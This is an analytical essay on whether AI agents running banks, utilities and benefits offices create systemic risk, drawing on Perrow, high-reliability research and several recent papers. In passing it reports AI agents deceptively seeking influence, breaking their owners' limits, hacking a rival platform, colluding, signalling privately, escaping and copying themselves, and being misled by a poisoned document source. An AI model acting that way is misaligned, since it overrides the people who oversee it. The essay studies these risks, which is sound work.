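# Do autonomous AI systems in critical infrastructure create a distinctive systemic risk?

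## What the question means

Banks, power companies and government offices have begun to give work to AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some researchers think that enough of these agents, under weak supervision, could bring down services that whole countries depend on. Others expect agents to fail as most software does, in one organisation at a time and with someone on hand to fix it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the words "systemic" and "distinctive" to mean different things.

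In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to decide which payments to release and which to hold for fraud checks. An electricity utility uses one to manage customer accounts, including disconnection for non-payment. A benefits office uses one to check claims and suspend the doubtful ones. A different firm built each agent, but all three agents run on the same underlying model, which one supplier hosts and updates.

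Suppose the benefits office's agent misreads a change in the housing rules and suspends several hundred valid claims. Claimants phone, a supervisor sees the pattern, and staff switch the agent off and reinstate the claims by hand. Some people go without money for a few days, which is serious for them. But the failure is local, because the office keeps paying everyone else and the bank and the utility are unaffected.

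Now suppose the supplier updates the model overnight, and the new version treats any missing field in a record as a sign of fraud. By morning the benefits office has suspended a large share of its claims, the bank is holding wages and rent, and the utility has cut off thousands of accounts it judged to be fake. Over the following weeks, households whose money never arrived fail to pay their electricity bills, and the utility's agent disconnects them as well. If most banks and benefits offices use that model, the payment and welfare systems as a whole have stopped working, and no single organisation can fix this by switching off its own agent.

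The word "most" matters because if only one bank, one utility and one office fail on the same morning, their customers are badly affected, but everyone else can still pay and get paid.

### The main terms

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would quickly harm many people, such as power, payments, transport, communications and core government services. Governments word their definitions differently, but Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, consider them largely similar. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the European Union's eleven sectors, which include energy, drinking water, banking and public administration. A benefits office, as part of public administration, therefore counts too, even if its failure harms people more slowly than a blackout, over days rather than minutes.

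An AI system is an agent if it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes the loop as planning a step, acting, observing the result and repeating. A language model does the planning. Software around the model turns its outputs into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back in. The same software can force the agent to stop and wait for approval, so an organisation can choose how much freedom to allow. A tool that only drafts decisions for a clerk to sign is not an agent in this sense.

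"Autonomous system" covers both AI agents and older, rule-based programs. A rule-based program can suspend every claim with a missing field without a clerk's approval, but a person wrote that rule. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent's user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and can change them as new information comes in.

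A governance failure is an organisation's failure to set, check or enforce limits on what a system it uses may do. Reed and colleagues find four stages in the regulatory regimes they studied: identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure, and correcting failures. The benefits office could fail at any stage, by not asking what the agent would do with incomplete records, not capping the number of claims it could suspend in a day, not monitoring that number, or not having a procedure for reversing a thousand suspensions at once. Reed and colleagues think agents make all four stages harder, because their actions are hard to predict and their explanations of those actions are unreliable.

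Systemic risk is the risk that a failure stops a whole system from doing its job, beyond the harm to the organisation where it began. Systemic failure and governance failure can each occur without the other. A badly run office can fail without affecting other organisations, while the bank, the utility and the benefits office might each have tested the model sensibly before the update and still have failed together after it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from engineering disasters, makes the general point that accidents can occur when no individual component has failed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how developers, operators and regulators may all make locally reasonable choices and still leave something important between their roles that nobody checks. It also grants that dividing responsibility can produce good checks if the roles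 are clear.

### Common cause and cascade

The overnight update caused failures at three organisations through one supplier. This is a common-cause failure, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single shared cause. The NRC warns against confusing it with common-mode failure, in which the parts also fail in the same way. The warning is useful for AI agents because different symptoms can hide a shared cause. The same flaw in the model led to held wages at the bank, suspended claims at the office and disconnections at the utility, so an investigator reading the three incident reports separately might not guess that they had one source.

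The later disconnections, which followed from missed bills, were a cascade, a failure that spreads because each failure causes others. The Harvard Electricity Policy Group (HEPG), in *Cascading*, defines the term for power engineering as an uncontrolled successive loss of parts of a grid that operators cannot keep within a planned area. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, use it for a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a disruption in another. They also describe escalating failures, in which one disruption worsens another that began independently. Their example is a broken water pipeline that takes longer to fix because a transport failure keeps the repair crew away.

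A cascade differs from a common cause in that the later failure would not have happened without the earlier one. The benefits office would have suspended its claims even if the bank had not failed, because the flaw reached it directly from the supplier, so those two failures had a common cause. The later disconnections would not have happened without the missed bills, so they were part of a cascade. The remedies also differ. If the three organisations had bought from three suppliers, the bad update would have hit only one of them. A month's grace before disconnection would have stopped the cascade but not the failures the update caused directly.

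Writers on AI often don't distinguish between systems failing at the same time from a shared cause and one system's failure causing another's. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, defines "cross-system cascade" broadly enough to include shared models as a pathway. They have reason to include them, because a map of pipes and power lines won't show which operators use the same model, but the broad definition makes evidence harder to interpret. Knowing that forty banks rely on one model helps us judge whether they might fail at the same time, but not, by itself, whether one bank's failure would bring down another.

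### Perrow's "Normal Accidents"

*Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after working on a position paper about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will produce serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The argument depends on these systems having two properties.

One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned, or that operators have forgotten or cannot see. Perrow contrasts this with linear interaction, where effects follow an expected or at least visible sequence. In the book's example of complexity, a tanker called the *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi because some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place. The gash opened where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, ran past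 a shaft fitting into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. They had no way of knowing that the accident had created a path from the cargo to the engine room, which no designer had planned.

The other property is tight coupling, a state in which one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system the process can't be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to do the job, and there is little slack. Substitutes exist only if somebody built them in beforehand. Gillette and colleagues give two examples from waterworks. A plant with a large stock of chlorine can keep running through a short transport stoppage, so its link to the roads is loose. Its electric pumps stop as soon as the power fails, so its link to the power supply is tight.

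A system can survive complexity or tight coupling alone. Small failures are common, and in a complex system a few of them will eventually combine in a way the operators don't understand. Loose coupling gives the operators time to stop, investigate and improvise, but in a tightly coupled system the trouble spreads while they are still working out what it is, and a sensible-looking intervention may make things worse. Adding safety devices doesn't reliably help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

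"Normal" here describes what the system is capable of, and Perrow expected these accidents to be uncommon, even rare. He also thought that some systems could become less complex and less tightly coupled, and his book credits better organisation and technology with achieving both in air traffic control. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators were even more hopeful. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recounts how, partly in reaction to Perrow, they studied how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents. Dietterich concludes that people and AI in high-risk work must together meet the standard of these "high-reliability organisations".

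Applying Perrow's theory to AI, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that the AI of the time was highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected the coupling to tighten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly adds that anyone who applies the theory to a particular deployment should describe the interactions in it. In the invented case, much of the coupling comes from the arrangements around the agents. A benefits office can often pay a day late, but a bank clearing wages on a Friday has a few hours, and the equipment that protects a power line has a fraction of a second.

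Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Chernobyl and Fukushima do not qualify because both were management failures, which complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. Fukushima's operator, for example, chose to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Writers on AI tend to miss this restriction. Bianchi and colleagues offer Chernobyl as an accident that unfolded much as the theory predicts, and Sharma and Pursiainen use "normal accidents" for small disruptions in AI systems that grow into outages, without asking how careful anyone was. If a disaster traces back to weak governance, better governance could have prevented it, so Perrow's argument that accidents are unavoidable covers only those that would remain after organisations had governed their AI agents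 well.

### Three readings of "distinctive"

On the most demanding reading, the risk is distinctive only if AI agents can cause a kind of failure that older software could not. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a possible example, in which agents running parts of an electricity grid develop ways of signalling to each other that engineers cannot interpret. An unforeseen disturbance then upsets their coordination and leads to a blackout that no isolated error explains. This scenario is hypothetical. To support it, researchers would need to demonstrate, in service or in a realistic test, a failure that goes away when engineers replace the agents with rule-based programs that have the same tasks and permissions.

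Claims of novelty need checking against that baseline. Reid and colleagues call some agent failures "genuinely new", including the repetition of a single flaw across every copy of an agent. They are comparing agents with human staff, who tend to make different mistakes from one another, but copies of an old rule-based program also share the same flaws. Reed and colleagues claim "novel systemic risks" as well. Agents that different firms deploy might converge on the same behaviour because their models and training data overlap, and that could turn out to be new. But dependence on a few cloud companies, also on their list, was a concern before anyone deployed an agent.

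A more modest reading, close to what most financial regulators hold, is that AI makes known kinds of failure more likely or larger, even if the mechanisms are all old. Testing this means comparing AI agents with older programs on how often systems from different organisations make the same errors at the same time, how fast failures spread between them, and how long failures take to undo. A single incident, however dramatic, is weak evidence without a rate to compare it with.

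Or AI may not change the risk in any important way. Agents would still fail, but about as often, as widely and for as long as ordinary software does, and the usual protections would still work. These include circuit breakers, which automatically halt activity when it passes a set limit, and fallbacks, which are other ways to do the job while the automated system is down. A long record of agent failures that stayed inside one organisation and were reversed by staff would favour this reading, if the agents had real control over something important. Even then, a few years without a widespread failure would be decent evidence against frequent ones but weak evidence against rare, very large ones.

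The answer could differ by sector. It could also affect which controls operators need, since a new kind of failure may require some that nobody has built yet, while a worse version of an old one may call only for more of those they already have.

### Scope

The question is about AI systems that organisations chose to deploy and that then fail. Criminals and hostile states also use AI to attack infrastructure, but that is a separate problem. Attacks matter here only where they trigger a weakness that deployed systems share. Thapa and colleagues describe such a case, in which an attacker corrupts a source of documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. This strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools go on using the same wrong information. How far the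 harm spreads depends on which other tools rely on the corrupted source and whether anyone checks the advice, so an honest mistake in the same source could have spread just as far.

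## The case for a distinctive systemic risk

Researchers who expect AI agents to cause infrastructure failures don't usually rest their case on one spectacular malfunction. They argue that many ordinary decisions, each sensible for the organisation that makes it, remove the things that normally keep a failure small. No single author sets out every step, but pieced together from several of them, the argument runs like this:

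1. Organisations hand decisions to AI agents, which are faster and cheaper than staff.
2. Most of those agents run on the same few models, so one flaw can reach many organisations at once.
3. The agents react to one another, directly or through markets and shared services, so one agent's mistake changes what the others do.
4. Each organisation checks its own agents, and nobody checks how all of them behave together.
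5. Fallbacks decay, as staff stop practising the manual version of the job and managers stop paying for spare capacity.
6. A routine lapse of governance, such as a missing limit or an untested update, can then stop a whole infrastructure from working.

Step 2 leads to a common-cause failure and step 3 to a cascade, and either could be enough. If models from different suppliers make different mistakes, step 2 would be weaker, but agents could still trigger failures in each other. Steps 4 and 5 explain why nobody catches the failure early or works around it. All five steps are matters of degree, and the conclusion follows only if each holds strongly enough. For example, an agent that handles 2% of a country's payments can fail completely without stopping the payment system.

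### Why proponents accept the steps

Competition is the main reason to expect step 1. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think that systems that act and adapt on their own will have an advantage over systems that wait for a person. They also give an economic reason to expect step 2. A leading model costs a great deal to train but is easy to copy, so its developer can spread the cost over millions of copies.

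Sharing a model changes the risk in a way that no single organisation can see from the inside. Suppose a hundred banks each face a 1% chance of a serious failure on the day after a model update. If their failures are independent, one bank fails on average, and the chance of ten or more failing together is less than one in a million. If all hundred run on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure per update, but there is now a 1% chance that every bank fails on the same day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the general rule, in which L stands for the loss in each part of the system and E for its expected value:

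E[L₁ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + … + E[Lₙ]

This holds whether or not the parts fail together, but dependence between them changes the chance of many severe losses at once. In practice, each loss would probably also be larger when banks fail together, because their customers would have no working bank to turn to.

A risk manager at any one of these banks would see the same 1% either way, which is the problem in step 4. Reed and colleagues add that nobody further up the supply chain has all the information either. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what the bank will use it for, and the bank may never hear about those weaknesses, probably because suppliers treat them as commercially confidential. Some risks appear only when the parts run together, so nobody could have reported them beforehand. Organisations also have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because doing so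 collects evidence that a regulator can use against them, while an organisation that barely looks can plausibly plead ignorance. If Reed and colleagues are right, governance lapses will be common even among organisations that have the resources to do better.

For step 3, Hammond and colleagues classify what can go wrong between agents. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. For example, two agents correcting the same voltage drop in a power system might together push the voltage too high, or rival generators' pricing agents might keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The report lists seven risk factors behind such failures, including private information and security attacks. Two of them are most relevant to infrastructure. "Network effects" include errors that pass from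 agent to agent, and failures that coincide because the agents are alike. "Destabilising dynamics" include feedback loops, in which agents that adapt to each other amplify a small disturbance.

The classification helps researchers decide where to look, but it isn't evidence of how often these failures happen. Hammond and colleagues accept that the risk factors are not specific to AI. In early 2025 they described groups of interacting advanced agents as rare and, where they did exist, often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. They also complained that developers were testing their systems in isolation, which would leave these failures unmeasured.

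In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would push a few automated systems into conditions unlike those they learned from, and they would begin to fail. Their failures would make conditions stranger still for other systems, which would fail in turn, while frightened people made mistakes of their own. The shock would therefore be a common cause of the first failures, which would then cascade. The systems would not need to be directly connected, because each failure would change the conditions in which the others operate.

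Christiano also explains why organisations might not prepare. Reducing their dependence on automation would be expensive, and nobody can say how large the systemic risk is, so they may wait for a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have the medium-sized failure that would have warned them.

Christiano's own worry goes further than the six steps. He finds it "very plausible" that training will by default produce some systems that seek influence, behave well for as long as that is useful to them, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. In his view, this differs from a normal accident because it leaves behind capable systems that people probably can't get rid of. That would be a new kind of failure even on the most demanding reading of "distinctive". But his worry depends on a claim about what goals AI systems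 will develop. The argument from weak governance doesn't depend on that claim, because the cascade he describes could happen among agents that pursue only their assigned tasks.

### A fictional cascade

The most detailed chain of events is fictional. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, opens with the "Great Agentic Cascade of July 2028", which kills hundreds of people and wipes trillions of dollars off stock markets. The essay discusses *Rewiring Democracy*, a book Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders.

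| What happens in the story | What already has precedent | What the story assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A minor bug hits a provider that manages traffic for large internet services | The internet outages of October and November 2025, by the essay's account | Nothing new |
| Companies' agents start up servers at other cloud firms | Software that switches to a backup automatically | Enough companies switch at once to swamp the other firms |
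| Agents at those firms suspect a cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow service to existing ones | Automatic defences that block suspicious traffic and sometimes block real customers | Several large firms make the same mistake, and nobody quickly overrides it |
| Companies fall back on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and utilities' agents order rolling blackouts | Rolling blackouts when supply falls short | The extra demand exceeds the grid's reserves, and utilities let agents order blackouts |
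| Millions of driverless cars pull over and trap ambulances and fire engines | Driverless cars that stop when they can't continue | Millions of cars depend on the cloud and stop where they block the road |
| Small investors' trading agents chase the price swings until the authorities close every market | Sudden crashes in markets with heavy automated trading | Amateurs' agents can overwhelm markets even though the big institutions have protected themselves |

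The electricity link looks the weakest. Moving work from a cloud firm's data centre to a company's own servers adds demand in one place but may reduce it in another, so the net increase could be small. The essay calls its story fiction and predicts that specialists will quibble with the details. Its larger claim is that the whole system can go badly wrong even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants. In the story, ordinary testing misses this danger because a company that tested whether its agent could switch servers would have seen it work as intended.

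Even here, large financial institutions have procedures that keep them out of the turmoil, and closing the markets gives engineers time to restore order. The essay doesn't explain why cloud firms and utilities, despite their experience with outages, had prepared nothing similar.

### The slow version

The same end could come gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt and typically caused by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken markets, political institutions and public trust over time. Eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off cascading failures and irreversible collapse. Existential risk here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. That is a far larger harm than a failed payment system,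 but the mechanism can operate on a smaller scale.

Suppose the AI agent at the benefits office fails badly every few months, and the office repairs each failure. After the first, experienced caseworkers stay late to reinstate claims, and claimants live on their savings. By the fifth, many of those caseworkers have left and the savings are gone. The fifth error is no bigger than the first, and an investigator who looked only at that error would find nothing unusual about it, but it leaves people without food or rent for weeks.

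But disruptions don't have to accumulate in this way, because organisations also learn from failures. An office that has restored claims by hand four times may be better at it the fifth time. Kasirzadeh suggests that past trends, expert judgment and regular monitoring could help to set the threshold at which accumulated damage becomes critical, but leaves that to other work. Until someone sets a threshold, a decade without a crisis can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. It would be easier to test if researchers tracked how long each service takes to recover from comparable failures. Longer recovery times as organisations gave more work to agents would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, while shorter ones would suggest that organisations were learning.

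In both Kasirzadeh's account and Christiano's, a long run of small failures would come before anything worse. In Kasirzadeh's, the small failures do lasting damage, while in Christiano's, people repair them so well that they get no warning of the large one. The same run of small failures would also appear if agents failed only locally and nothing worse ever followed. Counting incidents therefore can't distinguish these three possibilities without some record of how each incident affected spare capacity and recovery.

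### What agents add to older software

Much of the argument would hold for software with no AI in it. Financial firms used rule-based programs to make trading decisions long before they had agents, and an organisation that buys software has never been able to test how every other customer will use it. Staff can lose practice at a job whether a fixed program or an agent does it. On steps 1, 4 and 5, agents mostly extend an old problem to work that used to need judgment, such as deciding whether a claim with conflicting documents is genuine. This matters because it exposes more of a service to automated failure, but it fits the view that AI makes known risks worse.

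The newer part of step 2 is that agents at different firms may converge without any collaboration, as Reed and colleagues expect. If they do, buying from three suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. Two rule-based programs from different vendors, by contrast, share a flaw only where they share something specific, such as code, data or a design assumption. But Reed and colleagues overstate the contrast with people. Depositors in a bank run rush to withdraw their money without any agreement between them, which contradicts the claim that correlated behaviour among humans is always intentional. Their claim that agents could herd faster and more strongly than before is more defensible.

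Reed and colleagues also describe an agent's precise response as unpredictable and impossible to reproduce. This is in tension with the claim that agents may fail simultaneously, because random variation between agents would make their errors less likely to coincide. The two claims can both be true if agents tend to err in the same way on average but differ from case to case. The risk then depends on how strong that shared tendency is, which researchers have begun to measure.

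Step 3 depends most on agents choosing their own means. A fixed program works with the systems its programmers connected it to. An agent can pick up a new tool or, as Reed and colleagues point out, recruit other AI systems as assistants, creating a dependency that no system diagram shows. On Perrow's tanker, an accident opened the unplanned path, but an agent could open one while doing its job.

Reed and colleagues warn that an agent could also break free of limits its owner set if they hinder its goal. They cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. A rule-based program would do that only if someone had programmed the attack. One break-in is some evidence that agents can create links nobody planned, but much weaker evidence that such links would bring down an essential service.

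By contrast, most links in the 2028 story don't require agents. An engineer could write fixed rules for them, such as "if the main provider is down, rent servers elsewhere" or "if new requests surge, block new customers". Only the trading link, with its many inventive strategies, relies much on agents working out their own methods. If the rest of the chain is plausible, it is mostly an argument about automation and concentration, with AI as the reason companies automate so much more by 2028.

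### What a cascade claim has to specify

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an account of an AI catastrophe should identify the first action or failure, the dependencies that carry the harm from one system to the next, and the barriers that would normally stop it. It should also explain why those barriers would fail. Each part needs its own evidence. For claims about extinction, the paper also requires an explanation of why recovery would be impossible, but the other requirements apply equally to a failed payment system.

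The paper discusses a 2010 model by Buldyrev and colleagues in which networks that depend on each other are more fragile than isolated ones, and notes that applying the result requires evidence that actual infrastructure has such dependencies. Safeguards also need to be checked for shared dependencies, because two that rely on the same communications network may fail together. A cascade can also hinder its own repair. For example, a communications failure lasts longer if it stops repair crews from coordinating.

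By this standard, the fictional cascade describes the first action and the path better than most of the scholarly work does, but it has no evidence for the size of each effect and gives little detail about the barriers. Christiano outlines a path and one failed barrier, in that people can't manage without the machines, but his first event is just "some local shock". Reed and colleagues identify a mechanism in finance, where similar agents could cause rapid market movements, and a weak barrier, since the tools for protecting the financial system as a whole focus on human failure. They don't trace a particular case from start to finish. Hammond and colleagues catalogue mechanisms and call for the simulations and tests that could show which ones matter.

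*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* goes furthest in describing mechanisms for a particular infrastructure. Besides the private signalling between grid agents, its smart-grid scenario includes trading agents that herd, agents that tacitly collude in the energy market, and markets that become chaotic when different kinds of agent interact. In a second scenario, about social welfare, interacting agents end up implicitly scoring citizens. The paper constructs both scenarios from recent technical developments, calls its method exploratory, and describes research on these risks as only beginning. None of these works supplies evidence for every part of a cascade through real infrastructure.

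Proponents could fairly reply that the standard is too strict for this kind of accident. Nobody could have specified in advance the sequence of events that led to the tanker's explosion, and the same would be true of many failures in complex systems. As Christiano puts it, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." If the six links in the 2028 story were independent and each had an even chance, the whole chain would have less than a 2% chance, but that figure excludes the thousands of other chains that might lead to a similar result.

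Under this reply, proponents don't have to predict the exact sequence of failures, but they can still show that the conditions for one exist. They would need to show that the bank, the utility and the benefits office all use the same model, and find out how many accounts each agent can block before a person has to approve and how long staff would need to restore those accounts by hand. If each agent had to stop after fifty accounts and staff could restore them by lunchtime, the overnight update would disrupt the three organisations for a morning. If the agents had no limit and the damage took a month to undo, proponents would have a much stronger case.

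## The case that failures stay bounded and recoverable

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that organisations will mostly set limits of this kind, because those that let an unreliable system act without them will suffer for it. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people learned to use them. They use "normal" in almost the opposite sense to Perrow, whose normal accidents can't be prevented by trying harder. They mean that people can manage AI with methods they largely have already. The essay is about AI in general, and only a few of its examples, such as reactor control and share trading, come from infrastructure.

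### Why organisations might hold back

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system has to prove reliable on minor tasks before people give it important ones. They imagine a robot sent to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored the traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than let it make important decisions. A benefits office might likewise let an agent sort the post, then draft decisions, and only then suspend claims.

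As evidence of caution, they cite their earlier review of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most still used simple statistical methods that are decades old. They contrast these with a complex sepsis-prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect cases that nobody has noticed yet. The example supports their point that complex models are hard to test, but it also weakens their evidence of caution, because the tool passed its early tests and reached patients despite these flaws.

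An agent might prove reliable on minor claims over two years, but that record covers only the version that handled them. If the supplier replaces the model overnight and the office leaves the permissions unchanged, an untested system will have all the authority of the old one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's commercial argument is that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the companies' attitudes to safety helped cause these outcomes, though they attribute much of Cruise's failure to losing its licence, which a regulator took away. Competition would put even less pressure on a benefits office or a utility with a local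 monopoly, because their customers can't go elsewhere.

Where the market fails, they rely on regulation and liability. They argue that companies stop competing by cutting corners on safety once regulators make them bear the cost, for example through inspections, safety standards and liability for accidents. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all once competed this way because other people bore much of that cost. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing standards instead of lowering them to speed up its adoption.

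They also argue that the harm from careless adoption falls mainly on the country that adopts. A government that lets its industries deploy unsafe AI will mostly hurt its own citizens, so it has no obvious reason to race other governments to do it. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off an arms race as nuclear weapons did, and which was held back in many countries by a public backlash. This is a reasonable argument about what governments will want, but it isn't a reason to worry less about systemic risk, because an accident that stopped every payment in France would still count as local.

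### The engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways for an organisation to control its agents, and engineers have long used most of these methods on other systems.

| Safeguard | How it works | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The system goes to a safe state, chosen in advance, when it malfunctions | The utility's agent loses access to payment records, so the software around it cancels all pending disconnections |
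| Circuit breaker | Activity stops automatically when it passes a set limit | The benefits office's software blocks further suspensions once the agent has made fifty in a day |
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the access its task requires | The bank's agent can hold a payment but can't close an account |
| Redundancy | A second component can do the job if the first one fails | The bank keeps its old rule-based fraud filter ready to take over |
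| Reversible actions | Staff can undo what the agent did | The bank's agent holds a doubtful payment for a day instead of rejecting it |
| Audit and monitoring | People inspect samples of the agent's work, and alarms report unusual behaviour | Staff review a hundred disconnections a week, and an alarm sounds if the daily number doubles |

Circuit breakers have a precedent in finance. Markets added new trading halts after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in prices in which automated trading probably played a part.

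Narayanan and Kapoor consider having a person approve every action an extreme form of oversight, and they propose audits and monitoring instead. Requiring approval for every action loses most of the benefit of automation, so they expect staff to start approving actions without reading them, or a less careful competitor to win the business. Their alternative resembles a nuclear plant, where narrow automatic tools handle whatever has to happen faster than a person can react, and people keep control of the plant as a whole.

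Several of these safeguards work even if nobody understands why the agent went wrong. Suppose an agent wrongly suspends N claims and staff can reinstate r a day. Recovery then takes about N/r days. If staff can reinstate 200 a day and a circuit breaker stops the agent after 50 wrongful suspensions, the office recovers in a couple of hours. If the agent wrongly suspends 20,000 claims before it is stopped, recovery takes 100 working days.

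This sum doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, provided the agent can't tamper with the circuit breaker. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits.

Caps help even against a common-cause failure. If forty benefits offices use the same model and each has a cap of 50 suspensions a day, the bad update causes at most 2,000 wrongful suspensions a day nationwide, which a welfare system can survive. Without caps, the offices might also compete for the same temporary staff and the same supplier's helpline, so r would fall when N was largest.

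But a circuit breaker helps only if the organisation can tolerate the stoppage. The benefits office can go a day without suspending anyone with little harm. A bank whose agent stops after 50 held payments still has to handle the next one. If it releases everything, it risks letting fraud through, and if it holds everything, it stops paying people, which is the failure it wanted to avoid. It needs a fallback that doesn't run on the same model.

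Some actions are also only partly reversible. A bank can release withheld wages on Monday, but the family will already have spent the weekend without money. Reconnecting a house doesn't undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment lost power.

### Organisations that run dangerous systems safely

Perrow would object that each of these safeguards adds another part that can interact with the others. The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) note that studies of hazardous, tightly coupled organisations had generally concluded that most would "fail spectacularly at some point". They instead studied a group with a good record, the crews who launch and land jets on US Navy aircraft carriers.

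In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) drew on research into the carriers, the US air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid, including the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted, and the last two were critical infrastructure.

To explain how, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later studied what people in these organisations do and called it "collective mindfulness". The Academy of Management's *Want to Improve Hospitals* lists five habits that experts associate with such organisations: staff pay close attention to day-to-day operations, treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, prepare to recover from errors, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do.

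Naval aviation has become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts, not rates, and the aircraft and the amount of flying also changed over those sixty years, so good organisation can't explain the whole decline.

This research is good evidence that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely for long periods, but weaker evidence that they usually will, because the researchers picked organisations with good records. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, adds that the original studies covered units within larger organisations, such as flight operations on an aircraft carrier, and that these units may not be typical of the rest of the organisation.

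An organisation that brings in AI agents to save money might also remove the conditions that made these records possible. High-reliability organisations train constantly, have several people watching the same work, and use technology they know well. The carrier crews also depended on informal rules that, as Rochlin and colleagues observed, they took for granted and seldom put into words. A benefits office that replaced most of its caseworkers with an agent could lose such rules without knowing they existed. Its remaining staff also can't stay familiar with the technology if the supplier can change the model overnight.

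### The authors' exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company might be so big that it does catastrophic damage before its carelessness puts it out of business. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale when it misbehaves. They see the concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident, presumably because a company in that position could do harm in many other ways. They therefore propose spreading power out, with more competition between suppliers and more than one regulator, instead of trying to perfect the one agent.

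This exception may cover a lot of infrastructure. In the invented case, one supplier's update reaches the bank, the utility and the benefits office even though no single company runs everything. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this mechanism elsewhere in the essay, warning that attackers could exploit a weakness in one model across every application that relies on it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. They use it to argue against policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, but the danger exists without such policies if most organisations choose the same few suppliers.

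They also make exceptions for arms races, in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight, and for an agent that escapes and copies itself. They leave out military AI. They do expect AI to bring serious "systemic" risks, but by this they mean harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust, which are closer to the slow damage Kasirzadeh describes than to the sudden failure of a payment system.

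### What the critics say

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that they focused on careful institutions buying official systems and overlooked the doctors, lawyers and government staff who were taking up chatbots on their own. On this view, the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption.

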